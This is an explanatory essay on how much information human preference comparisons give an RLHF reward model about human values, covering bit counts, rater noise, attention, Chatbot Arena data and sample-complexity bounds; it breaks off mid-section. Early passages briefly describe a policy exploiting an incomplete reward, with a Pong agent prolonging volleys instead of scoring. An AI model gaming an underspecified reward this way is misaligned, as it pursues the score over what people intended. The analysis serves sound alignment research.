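# How much human preference comparisons can tell an AI system about human values

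## What is the argument that comparisons carry too little information?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. A developer shows a person, the rater, two answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. Developers use large collections of these preference comparisons in place of a written definition of good behaviour, which nobody has managed to produce. One objection is that each comparison carries very little information, while describing human values may take a great deal, so the comparisons may leave much of what people want unspecified.

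### From one choice to a trained model

Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, shows two replies from February 2025, one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by ChatGPT, to the same request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem is in neat couplets, and the other is looser and jokes about a three-second memory. If a rater picks the second, the developer's record contains only the prompt, the two poems and which one the rater chose. That record would be the same whether the rater liked the joke or just disliked couplets.

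The developer pools this record with thousands of others and fits a reward model, a network that gives any answer a single score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

The left side is the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance. If A's score is 1 point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is 3 points higher, the chance is 95%. Chess ratings work similarly. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change them.

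In the last stage, the developer trains the chatbot, now called the policy, to produce answers that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes the same three steps and notes that developers often repeat them in rounds. Within a round, though, the rater doesn't judge the policy's answers during this last stage, so the score is the policy's only feedback on them.

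According to Lambert, that score has to summarise helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, and it also reflects things nobody meant to include, such as the rater's culture and the layout of the rating screen.

### The backflip

The modern form of the method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which raters compared one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. In the best-known experiment, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes these as "900 bits of feedback", an early example of counting labels in bits.

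The result is impressive, but a backflip is a simple target. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and OpenAI published the six lines of code. The code multiplies the speed of backward rotation by the sum of a constant and three terms, for height, joint movement and backward sliding, with weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. This reward produced a clumsier flip than the learned one. The argument that comparisons carry too little information starts from the fact that nobody has a six-line function for a good answer to a medical question.

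### Bits, entropy and mutual information

Information theory measures a message by how much uncertainty it removes. The unit is the bit: the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. A fair coin toss yields one bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten yields about 0.47 bits on average, because an observer could mostly have guessed the result. This average is the entropy of the coin. For a coin with probability p of heads it equals

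$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which never exceeds 1.

In the game of twenty questions, a player who halves the remaining possibilities each time can identify one object among 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. A player who opens with "is it a toaster?", when a toaster is one possibility in a million, will almost certainly hear "no" and learns about 0.00002 bits on average. Better questions can raise that average to one bit per answer, but no higher.

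Entropy can overstate how much a reply reveals, however. If the person answering secretly tosses a coin for each reply, every reply has a full bit of entropy, but the guesser learns nothing about the object. What the guesser learns is measured by mutual information, which is the entropy of the reply minus the entropy it would still have for someone who already knew the object. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) proves that when a rater misses the relevant difference between two answers and has no other leaning, the preference labels look like fair coin tosses, with maximal entropy and no information about the reward. One bit per comparison is therefore an upper limit, and rater noise puts real labels below it.

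### The premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. A preference comparison gives at most one bit about the rater's values.
2. A dataset holds N comparisons, and so gives at most N bits.
3. Human values take more than N bits to specify or, in another version, have more independent dimensions than N comparisons can fix.
4. So the comparisons leave the reward partly undetermined.

A reason for concern usually follows: a policy that pursues a high score may sacrifice whatever the reward leaves undetermined.

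The first premise, that a comparison carries at most one bit, follows mathematically if the rater has only two options. Christiano and colleagues also let raters declare a tie, which raises the maximum to log₂3, or about 1.58 bits, but doesn't change the argument much. The second premise, that the bits from each comparison add up, can overstate the total, because a comparison adds less information when earlier ones already predict its outcome. Xing analyses a dataset of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of two models. Ties make up 31% of the votes. The remaining 40,000 or so carry at most 40,000 bits, enough to store 5,000 characters of plain text, or some 800 words, which does seem very little for describing what people care about.

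The argument then depends on the third premise, about how much information human values contain, and on whether comparisons are the learner's only source of information about them.

The 2017 experiments give an early example of the worry about optimisation. Christiano and colleagues trained some reward models only on comparisons from the start of training, before the agent had learned to play. On the video game Pong, the resulting reward captured "only part of the true reward". The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long, repetitive volleys. This is what the argument predicts for a reward with a missing piece. But the researchers gave these runs about as many labels as the full method, so the missing piece came from which clips the comparisons covered, not from a shortage of bits.

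### Who has made the argument

No single paper seems to be the standard source for this argument. Parts of it appear across the literature, often in a sentence or two motivating a richer kind of feedback.

Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) state the first premise most plainly. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, a robotics paper, they write that each comparison provides at most one bit and call this "the fundamental limitation" of preference-based learning. They want people to give robots short spoken corrections instead. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) had made the same complaint about language models in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, writing that a comparison conveys "limited information" per human evaluation and that a written comment conveys more. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023), a theoretical paper,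 points out that anyone who has the numerical rewards can work out the preferences from them, so preferences contain "arguably less information than scalar rewards".

These three claim that comparisons are inefficient, not that human values contain too much information for comparisons to convey. Collecting more comparisons might therefore be enough.

Casper and colleagues come closer to the conclusion. They list the trade-off between feedback that is rich and feedback that is easy to collect among the fundamental limitations of RLHF, which no improvement within the method would fully remove. Their main complaint is that comparisons do not show precisely how strongly a rater prefers something. In their example, action A is always worth 1 to the evaluator. Action B is worth 10, but the evaluator recognises this in only 40% of cases and otherwise judges B worthless. Comparisons favour A, although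 B is worth more on average. They also argue that many different reward functions can fit the same dataset, "even in the limit of infinite training data". This argument reaches step 4 without steps 1 to 3. If two reward functions predict identical choices on every pair that raters could ever see, no number of labels will separate them, however many bits each label carries.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) describe a different source of ambiguity in *From Weights to Words*, where they call binary preferences "informationally sparse". Two options usually differ in many respects, potentially thousands, and the choice does not show which of them mattered. Their example is a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People infer that the student likes small classes, but a standard Bradley–Terry model treats every difference that its inputs represent as an equally plausible cause,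 in principle including the fact that Brown comes first in the alphabet. However, Wojtowicz and colleagues do not accept the third premise for ordinary cases. They suppose that a fairly small set of factors drives most choices in many everyday domains, and they build their method on that assumption.

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists the claim that pairwise preferences can serve as "a basis of human values" as a presumption that practitioners rely on but have not shown to be true. This doubt concerns the whole approach, not the amount of information that comparisons carry.

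The forum post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* comes closest to making the full argument. It uses a formula from earlier work on learning from demonstrations to calculate that values with 1,000 dimensions could require 20 billion samples, roughly 200 times as many as values with 10 dimensions. It concludes that people's values are learnable only if evolution passed them through a low-dimensional bottleneck. The calculation does not support so strong a conclusion, because the formula counts demonstrations of behaviour rather than comparisons, and it gives a number of samples that is enough for learning, whereas the argument needs a number below which learning must fail.

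Two papers do prove limits of that second kind. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats the human as a channel of limited capacity and shows that the error of any learner has a floor. In the simplest case, with M equally likely candidates for what the person wants and a channel that carries C bits, the chance of a wrong guess is at least

$$1 - \frac{C + 1}{\log_2 M}.$$

With one bit of feedback and 1,024 candidates the floor is 80%, and with a million candidates it is about 90%. The number of labels does not appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that "adding labels alone cannot cross the bound". But the set-up draws a new target for each piece of feedback, as if every question in the guessing game were about a different object. Human values stay at least partly the same from one question to the next, and when the target is fixed, the information from each answer adds to what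 earlier answers gave.

Xing proves a bound for the fixed target in which the information from successive labels adds up and replaces C, so the floor falls as attentive labels come in. The argument depends on this theorem. Suppose, for illustration, that specifying someone's values took a million bits. Then 40,000 perfect labels would leave at least a 96% chance of picking the wrong candidate. But the bound concerns picking exactly the right candidate out of an astronomically large set, and a near neighbour might serve just as well.

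The same kind of count exists for reinforcement learning in general. Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, estimates that a model trained on long chains of reasoning gains less than one bit per 10,000 tokens (word fragments) it generates. Such training continues to work anyway, which *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), by a blogger who at first agreed with Ord's reasoning, describes as a long-standing puzzle. A low bit count is evidently not enough to show that training will fail.

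### Dimensions, precision and description length

One problem with the third premise is that "how big are human values?" can mean at least three things, and the argument tends to switch from one meaning to another.

It can mean the number of value dimensions, which are attributes such as honesty or brevity whose weights in a person's judgement can vary independently. It can also mean the precision wanted for each weight. The total information is the number of dimensions multiplied by the bits needed for each weight. Specifying a weight to about one part in a thousand takes about 10 bits, so ten dimensions take about 100 bits and a thousand take about 10,000, which is only a quarter of the ceiling for the Chatbot Arena votes. So "human values have a thousand dimensions" does not establish the third premise, even if it is true. Defending the premise on these terms requires many more dimensions,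 much finer weights, or showing that real labels carry far less than one bit each.

The version of the argument that directly compares the number of dimensions with the number of comparisons has a related gap. It resembles the rule that solving for d unknowns takes d equations. But a comparison is weaker than an equation, because it shows only that one weighted total probably exceeds another. It narrows the range of possible weights without determining any of them exactly, and how far the range has to narrow again depends on the precision required.

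The third meaning is the length of a full description, including what "honesty" is as well as how much it matters. This could be far longer. A commenter on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* points out that a language model may represent "elephant" as a single direction among its internal numbers, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one 16-bit number. The number works only for a receiver that already has the concept. Another participant suggests a rough upper limit of about 8 gigabytes, arguing that models of that size contain a decent approximation of goodness along with everything else they encode. That is about 64 billion bits, compared with 100 for the ten weights above.

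The backflip example shows that how much information comparisons must carry depends on what the receiver already has. The hand-written reward has three adjustable weights, each with one significant digit. Its full text is about 200 characters, or 1,600 bits as a computer stores them, which is more than the 900 comparisons could carry. The robot still learned to flip because many different rewards lead to a backflip, so it did not have to recover that text or even that function. The text is short only because the simulator already supplies the robot's height and speed of rotation as ready-made numbers.

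## How much does one comparison tell a learner?

Most real comparisons fall short of the one-bit ceiling, because the learner can partly predict the answer and the rater sometimes errs.

Suppose a learner is already 90% sure that answer A is better than answer B. If the rater never errs, the learner should expect a vote for A with probability 0.9, and the label gives 0.47 bits of information on average. If the rater is right only 95% of the time, the probability of a vote for A becomes 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. A vote with that probability has an entropy of 0.584 bits, but 0.286 bits of that comes from the rater's random errors, so the learner gets only about 0.30 bits on average.

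If the learner starts with no idea, the label's entropy is one bit, and the information it carries is

$$C = 1 - H(p),$$

where p is the chance that the rater gives the correct label and H is the entropy formula for a coin. Information theorists call C the capacity of a noisy channel, in this case a line that transmits a 0 or a 1 and sometimes flips it. An accuracy of 95% gives 0.71 bits, 73% gives about 0.16, and 50% gives nothing.

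The drop to 0.16 is steeper than most people would guess. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (2017) suggests an explanation by treating preference questions as noisy channels. A rater who is right 73% of the time behaves like one who answers correctly 46% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin. If the learner could tell which answers were coin tosses, it could discard them and keep an average of 0.46 bits per label. Because it can't, it loses about two thirds of that information.

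### How often raters agree

Researchers rarely have an answer key for preferences, so they report how often two raters agree. A typical figure is 73%, but that isn't p, because a disagreement can come from either rater's mistake. If both raters are right with probability p and err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73.$$

The solution is p ≈ 0.839, so each label carries about 0.36 bits, more than twice the figure from treating 73% as the accuracy. Shared mistakes would lower this estimate, because two raters who fall for the same confidently stated error agree without being right.

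The 73% figure dates from early work on language models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters who compared summaries of Reddit posts agreed with each other 72% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) found similar agreement among the raters who labelled its training data, and slightly more among a second group who had not taken the screening test.

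Newer measurements cover a wider range of tasks. For *GDPval* (2025), professionals compared work by AI models with work by people in their own occupation. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, and in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people made the same comparisons again after three days. Experts re-judged some of the votes for *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper on the voting site, and for *VisionArena* (2024), which covers a similar site for chatbots that handle images. The last column of the table assumes that errors are independent and that the learner has no prior idea of the answer.

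| Source | Whose choices | Agreement | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *STATe-of-Thoughts*, 2026 | Two raters, persuasiveness | 56.0% | 0.09 |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 2026 | One rater, three days apart | 68.0% | 0.28 |
| *GDPval*, 2025 | Two professionals | 70.8% | Not comparable: ties count as half |
| *VisionArena*, 2024 | Two experts, ties excluded | 77% | 0.44 |
| *Chatbot Arena*, 2024 | Two experts, two sets of pairs | 79.4% and 89.8% | 0.48 and 0.70 |
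| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022 | Two training raters; two from the second group | 72.6%; 77.3% | 0.36; 0.44 |

Effort alone doesn't seem to bring agreement close to 100%. The professionals in *GDPval* spent an average of 109 minutes on each comparison, at a cost of about $86, and agreed only 70.8% of the time.

The highest figures in the table come from comparisons between unevenly matched models. The *Chatbot Arena* experts compared GPT-4-Turbo with two much weaker models, Llama-2-13b and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Such pairs are easy for raters to judge, but a learner can also easily predict the result, so the 0.70 bits in the table is probably too high. *GDPval* shows the same pattern, with agreement highest for the least capable models.

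Some published agreement figures are much higher because the researchers removed disagreement first. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, up to a maximum of 1, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more. The researchers collected three to five ratings for each pair, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. This filtering may well improve the dataset, but it means the 0.89 does not measure how reliable a single rater is.

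*Learning to summarize from human feedback* allows a rough test of whether raters' errors are independent. On pairs with enough labels, the majority choice of three raters matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, up from 72% for a single rater. If raters and researchers were all equally accurate and erred independently, the majority would match about 78% of the time. If raters all got the easy pairs right and guessed at random on the hard ones, taking a majority would not help. So treating errors as independent looks like a reasonable approximation for that dataset.

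The same project usually collected only one label per pair so that it could cover more pairs, which gives more information per label. At an accuracy of 84%, three labels on one pair give about 0.71 bits in total, while one label on each of three unrelated pairs gives about 1.09. Even a noisy label carries a little information, and the researchers found that discarding low-confidence labels, or the work of less reliable raters, did not improve the reward model.

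At 0.16 to 0.36 bits each, the roughly 40,000 decisive Chatbot Arena votes provide between 6,000 and 15,000 bits in total. The earlier example of a thousand value dimensions required 10,000 bits, so with a realistic level of noise, the votes may or may not provide enough.

### When disagreement is not error

These calculations treat every disagreement as somebody's mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that when raters disagreed about a pair, they often just wanted different things. Some liked longer answers or a different layout, and others disagreed about whether the model should have refused. *Chatbot Arena* also attributed most of the disagreement between experts to prompts with no correct answer, where either reply was defensible. It attributed most of the additional 5 to 10 points of disagreement between experts and ordinary visitors to mistakes, such as missed factual errors.

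If two people have different tastes, each person's labels may match their own values perfectly and be noisy only as evidence of a shared standard. Whether 0.36 bits is the right figure therefore depends on whose values the developer wants to learn.

Differences between people can't be the whole explanation, though, because people also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants chose the same answer again in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first called "much better" and 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better". Under the same assumptions as before, a strong preference provides about 0.38 bits and a slight one about 0.13. The sample is small, so the overall 68% could be ten points off in either direction, and some participants who didn't repeat their choice may have moved to "about the same" rather than switching sides.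 Still, the result suggests that a good part of the noise would remain in a dataset with only one rater.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of the pairs they had discussed. Some of the increase may be due to politeness, but it also fits the idea that people often miss things they would care about if a colleague pointed them out.

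### What error-free choices would hide

Noise in a rater's choices can help a learner tell how strongly the rater prefers one option to another. If a rater never errs and prefers A to B and B to C, the learner gets the order from a few labels, and repeating the comparisons adds nothing. The learner can never find out from them whether A is slightly or enormously better than B.

A rater who follows the Bradley–Terry model reveals the size of the reward gap between two options by choosing inconsistently. If the rater picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 95% of the time, the reward gaps are about 1 and 3 points. Measuring a gap this way takes many votes. About 80 votes on the first pair would estimate the 73% with a standard error of 5 percentage points, which puts the gap at 1 point, give or take 0.25. Unlike repeated votes from an error-free rater, though, these keep adding information.

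*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this for agents that act step by step in a simple formal environment. With unlimited comparisons and Bradley–Terry noise, a learner can recover the reward for every step possible in the environment. With error-free comparisons, it can never determine the scale of the reward, and in some environments it can't distinguish the true reward from any distortion that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) likewise notes that structured noise can give a learner information that the underlying preferences alone would not.

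Skalse and colleagues warn that this benefit relies "very heavily on the precise structure of the decision noise", and that their result assumes raters judge every pair many times. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, think neither condition holds in practice. Their counterexample to the first condition compares two corrections, one that fixes an obvious spelling slip and one that removes dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the corrected answer in both cases. Bradley–Terry therefore assigns the two corrections about the same value, because it infers value from how often people choose an answer, which reflects how easy the choice was and not always how much it mattered.

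Their second objection is that most datasets contain a single label per pair, and nobody can estimate a percentage from one vote. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that two widely used datasets, Anthropic's HH and PRISM, have one rater per prompt. Zhang and colleagues' dataset has at least ten raters on 2,582 prompts, which they describe as a first for a general preference dataset. I find this objection weaker than the spelling example, because a reward model can pool similar pairs, so a hundred comparisons of the same sort stand in for a hundred votes on one pair.

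 The pooling works only as far as the model is right about which pairs are similar.

### Close calls and hidden differences

In the spelling example, the same choice frequency reflects different stakes. Xing explains in general how this happens, starting from raters' limited attention. The idea comes from rational inattention, a branch of economics in which people weigh the benefit of gathering information against the effort it takes. A rater who would have to check six references to find the flaw in an answer may reasonably decide not to.

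In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice, meaning the logarithm of the chance of picking A divided by the chance of picking B, are

$$\ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \eta + \beta\Delta.$$

Here Δ is the difference in reward that the rater would find after considering all the relevant information. The multiplier β represents attention, which is low when that information is hard to get. The term η covers default habits, such as picking the first answer or the one with tidier formatting. If η = 0 and β = 1 for every pair, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Xing derives a formula of this form for an ideally rational but inattentive rater, then adopts it as a simplified description of real raters.

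Suppose two poems are almost equally good, with Δ = 0.2, and the rater reads both carefully, so β = 1. The rater picks the better poem 55% of the time. Now suppose one of two medical answers has a wrong dose buried in a long table. The difference in quality is large, with Δ = 4, but the rater barely notices it, so β = 0.05. The rater again picks the better answer 55% of the time. Xing calls the first pair "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". A Bradley–Terry learner assigns both pairs the same small reward gap, which greatly understates the difference between the medical answers.

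The uninformative coin toss described earlier is the case where β and η are both zero. When β is small but not zero, the information in a label is approximately

$$I \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(\eta)\big(1-\sigma(\eta)\big)\,\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta),$$

in units of about 1.44 bits. Var(Δ) is the variance of the reward difference, or how uncertain the learner was about it beforehand. With no default habit and a variance of 1, this comes to about 0.18β² bits. At β = 0.2 a label carries 0.007 bits, so it takes about 140 of them to match one perfect label. Halving attention cuts the information to a quarter. The square appears because entropy is nearly flat around 50%, so a small tilt in the odds barely reduces it.

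Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine a number, falls in the same way. One label provides at most β²/4. With 100 labels on a pair, any unbiased estimate of Δ therefore has a standard error of at least 0.2 when β = 1, and at least 1 when β = 0.2.

Xing also gives a minimum number of labels for the simplest possible task. The learner knows that the reward difference is either δ or −δ and has to decide which answer is better, with a chance of error no greater than α. It needs at least

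$$n \ge \frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{\beta^2\delta^2}$$

independent labels. For α = 0.05 and βδ = 0.2, which is the 55% case again, that is 3.24 / 0.04 = 81 labels to settle one pair. This is a floor, and the real requirement is higher. The best rule in this situation is a majority vote, which needs about 270. If attention halves, the floor rises to 324.

Attention does seem to vary this much between people, at least in a simpler task. Xing reanalyses an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference is known for every choice. The estimated β ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. For small differences, that sixfold range means a 36-fold range in information per label. On average, a choice carried 0.33 bits about the signed difference but only 0.0001 bits about its size. Response times carried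 more about the size. The 0.33 bits is close to the 0.36 from agreement rates, though judging angles is not much like judging chatbot answers, and β here includes eyesight as well as effort.

### Why more labels may not help

With enough votes, a learner can find out that raters choose A over B 73% of the time, or log-odds of 1, but it can't work out why. Perhaps A is better by 1 point and raters are fully attentive. Perhaps A is better by 10 points and raters are only a tenth as attentive. Or perhaps A is worse by 1 point, but a default habit worth 2 points, such as a liking for bullet points, outweighs the difference. All three explanations predict exactly the same votes.

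Xing proves that for any set of rewards, some combination of attention and default habits reproduces the observed choice frequencies. Each label constrains only the total η + βΔ, so more labels give a more precise estimate of the total but don't separate its parts.

The result is strong partly because it places no limit on how attention and habits vary from pair to pair. If raters had no default habits, the majority would always favour the better answer, and only the size of the difference would be in doubt. Developers can shuffle the positions of the answers so that a preference for the left-hand side favours neither one, but this doesn't correct for a liking for bullet points, because the bullet points move with the answer.

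Uneven attention can put answers in the wrong order even when no default habits are involved. Xing's example has three answers, with true rewards of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Raters are most attentive when comparing B with C and least attentive when comparing A with C. In one version, the majority preference is correct for every pair, with raters preferring A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%.

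In log-odds, A beats B by 0.4 and B beats C by 2, so if a single set of scores fit the votes, A would beat C by 2.4, or 92% of the time. A actually beats C 60% of the time. No set of scores fits all three results, so the Bradley–Terry model can only approximate them. If the three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives A about 0.98, B about 1.11 and C zero. B ranks first because it beat C so heavily, although it is worse than A and lost to A directly.

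The error depends on the mix of pairs as well as on the raters. When the log-odds are small, the ranking becomes correct once the A–B pair is more than twice as common as each of the others. So two developers with identical raters and answers could get opposite rankings because they sampled the pairs differently.

### The Chatbot Arena test

If a single score explains the votes, the log-odds around any loop, such as from A to B to C and back to A, must add up to zero. In the three-answer example they add up to 2, so researchers can tell that no single score explains those votes.

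Xing looked for such loops in the Chatbot Arena votes, treating each chatbot as one item. Xing dropped ties and kept only pairs of chatbots with at least 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 chatbots. The cyclic part, which no set of scores can reproduce, made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds. Chance alone produces some cycles, so Xing also simulated 2,000 datasets in which the votes were generated from a single score for each chatbot. The cyclic part averaged 2.5% in these datasets and reached 4.2% in fewer than 1% of them.

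Forcing the votes into a single score loses about 0.003 bits per comparison, or perhaps 0.001 after allowing for sampling noise. That is at most about 2% of the 0.16 to 0.36 bits that a label might carry, so using one score per model does little harm when ranking chatbots by overall popularity.

Xing is cautious about the cause of the cycles, because they can also appear when votes from different people and different kinds of prompts are pooled, even if every voter is fully attentive. The platform also chooses which models to compare, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes that the platform changes its sampling as models are added and removed. The excess of cycles was largest for coding prompts, where checking an answer takes the most effort, and absent for mathematics, but the data were too limited to settle the matter. Counting ties as half a win for each side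 weakened the overall result to p = 0.06.

The test also uses averages over thousands of prompts, so it can't show how often voters miss a serious flaw in a particular answer. It would not detect a consistent preference for one model's style, because that preference raises the model's score without creating a cycle.

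## How many comparisons does it take to fix many dimensions?

Whether the 6,000 to 15,000 bits in the Chatbot Arena votes are a lot or a little depends on how many bits a learner needs. That number is easiest to calculate when values have a simple form that the learner knows in advance. Suppose every answer has a score on each of d known attributes, such as honesty, brevity and warmth, and the rater's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of those scores. The learner then only has to find the d weights, which represent the rater's values.

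### Cutting the space of weights

A choice between two answers depends only on how they differ. Write x for the list of differences between A and B, one number per attribute, and w for the list of weights. A rater who never errs picks A whenever

$$w\cdot x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d > 0.$$

With two attributes, the weights can be drawn as an arrow on a map where honesty runs east and brevity runs north. Doubling both weights changes none of the rater's choices, so the learner only needs to find the arrow's direction. If the rater likes both attributes, the arrow points somewhere between east and north.

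Suppose A is 2 points more honest than B but 1 point less brief, and the rater picks A. Twice the honesty weight must exceed the brevity weight, so the arrow points less than 63 degrees from east. In the next pair, one answer is 1 point more honest and the other is 1 point briefer, and the rater picks the briefer one. The brevity weight must therefore exceed the honesty weight, so the arrow points more than 45 degrees from east, and the two choices together have narrowed its range from 90 degrees to 18.

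With three attributes, each choice divides the space of possible weights with a plane through the origin, and the true weights lie on one side of it. The same geometry holds in a thousand dimensions. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) use the standard name "version space" for the set of weights consistent with every choice. The learner must shrink that set until all the weight vectors left in it point in nearly the same direction.

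### The counting bound

Suppose the learner wants the direction of w to within a small angle ε. Directions in d dimensions form the surface of a sphere, which has d − 1 independent coordinates, and covering it with patches of radius ε takes at least about (1/ε)^(d−1) patches. N yes/no choices can produce at most 2^N different records, and the learner needs a different record for each patch it might have to name. So

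$$2^N \ge (1/\varepsilon)^{d-1}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad N \ge (d-1)\log_2(1/\varepsilon).$$

For ε = 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees, each dimension takes 6.64 bits, so 100 dimensions take about 660 bits and 10,000 take about 66,000. At 0.16 bits per label, the low end of the earlier estimates, the minimum is about 4,100 labels for 100 dimensions and 415,000 for 10,000. This minimum grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, and ten times the precision adds only 3.3 bits per dimension.

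An angle of 0.01 radians is a strict standard. If the differences between answers are spread evenly over all directions, two sets of weights at angle ε disagree about which answer is better in a fraction ε/π of pairs, or 0.3% when the angle is 0.01. A developer who accepts disagreement on 5% of pairs can use an angle of 0.157 radians, or 9 degrees, which requires 2.7 bits per dimension.

Jamieson and Nowak prove a bound of the same kind for rankings in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011). They place n items at known points in a d-dimensional space and assume that a person has an ideal point in that space and prefers whichever item is closer to it. Comparing two items then shows which side of the plane halfway between them the ideal point is on. These planes divide the space into cells, one for each possible ranking. The number of cells grows like n^(2d), so any method needs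 on the order of 2d·log₂n comparisons to find an arbitrary ranking.

For 1,000 items in ten dimensions, the formula gives about 200 comparisons. Ranking 1,000 unrelated items takes at least 8,500, so knowing how the items relate to each other cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of more than 40. The theorem assumes that the learner knows exactly where every item lies and that the person never makes a mistake.

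Fano's inequality extends this kind of counting to noisy answers, and the lower bounds on error that Cao and Xing prove are examples of it. If the whole dataset carries I bits about the weights, a learner that has to pick one of M equally likely candidates errs with probability at least 1 − (I + 1)/log₂M. Xing's version holds even when the learner chooses each question based on earlier answers. The inequality can be applied to angles by using candidates at least 2ε apart, so that an estimate within ε of the truth identifies the right one. For 100 dimensions and ε = 0.01, log₂M is about 560. Two thousand labels at 0.16 bits each carry at most 320 bits, so any learner picks the wrong candidate at least 43% of the time. The lower bound reaches zero at about 3,500 labels, but this doesn't show that 3,500 labels are enough.

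### Random pairs and noisy raters

Learning from random pairs, which is roughly what most datasets contain, takes far more comparisons than the counting bound. Once the version space is small, nearly every random plane misses it, so the learner can already predict the rater's choice. Ge and colleagues note that even with error-free raters, the number of random comparisons needed to predict all but a fraction ε of choices grows like d/ε. For 100 dimensions and ε = 0.01, that is on the order of 10,000, compared with 660 under the counting bound.

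Jamieson and Nowak prove that in ten dimensions, a random sample must include at least 93% of all pairs to have an even chance of determining the full ranking. For 1,000 items, that means 466,000 comparisons. A learner that chooses each pair based on earlier answers needs only on the order of d·log n comparisons on average, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of items. Random sampling needs so many because a full ranking includes the order of items that are almost tied, and only a few specific comparisons can settle each near-tie.

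Rater noise adds a further cost. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse the standard way of fitting a reward model and prove that, with n labels, the error in the weights is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

Setting this equal to ε gives n = d/ε². With ε = 0.01, 100 dimensions require a million labels and 10,000 dimensions require 100 million. As in opinion polling, halving the error takes four times as many labels.

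The result assumes that the reward is exactly linear in fixed features that the learner knows. For a language model, the features Zhu and colleagues have in mind are the numbers that a pretrained model computes just before its last layer. They also assume that the weights are bounded and that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. The rate is close to the best possible, since they prove a lower bound for the quality of the resulting policy that matches it up to a constant factor.

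A label carries 0.16 bits only while the learner can't predict the answer at all, and here the learner soon has a fairly good estimate of the weights. This is why it takes a million labels, rather than 4,100, to supply the 660 bits the learner needs. At 0.16 bits each, a million labels would carry 160,000 bits, but they actually average less than a thousandth of a bit each. Multiplying the number of labels by a fixed number of bits can therefore overstate the total by a factor of hundreds.

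Noise can have a worse effect than this when the pairs are badly chosen. Ge and colleagues prove that if every pair is almost a tie, the labels are nearly random and the number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with the accuracy required. If the pairs are well spread out, it grows only polynomially. The bad case matters less than it seems to, because the wrong answer in an almost tied pair is almost as good as the right one.

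### Attributes that comparisons barely measure

The total number of labels also hides how unevenly they inform a learner about different attributes. Fisher information, which measured how precisely labels determine a single number, becomes a table when there are d weights to find. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a university course, gives it for one comparison as

$$\mathcal{I} = p(1-p)\,x x^{\top}.$$

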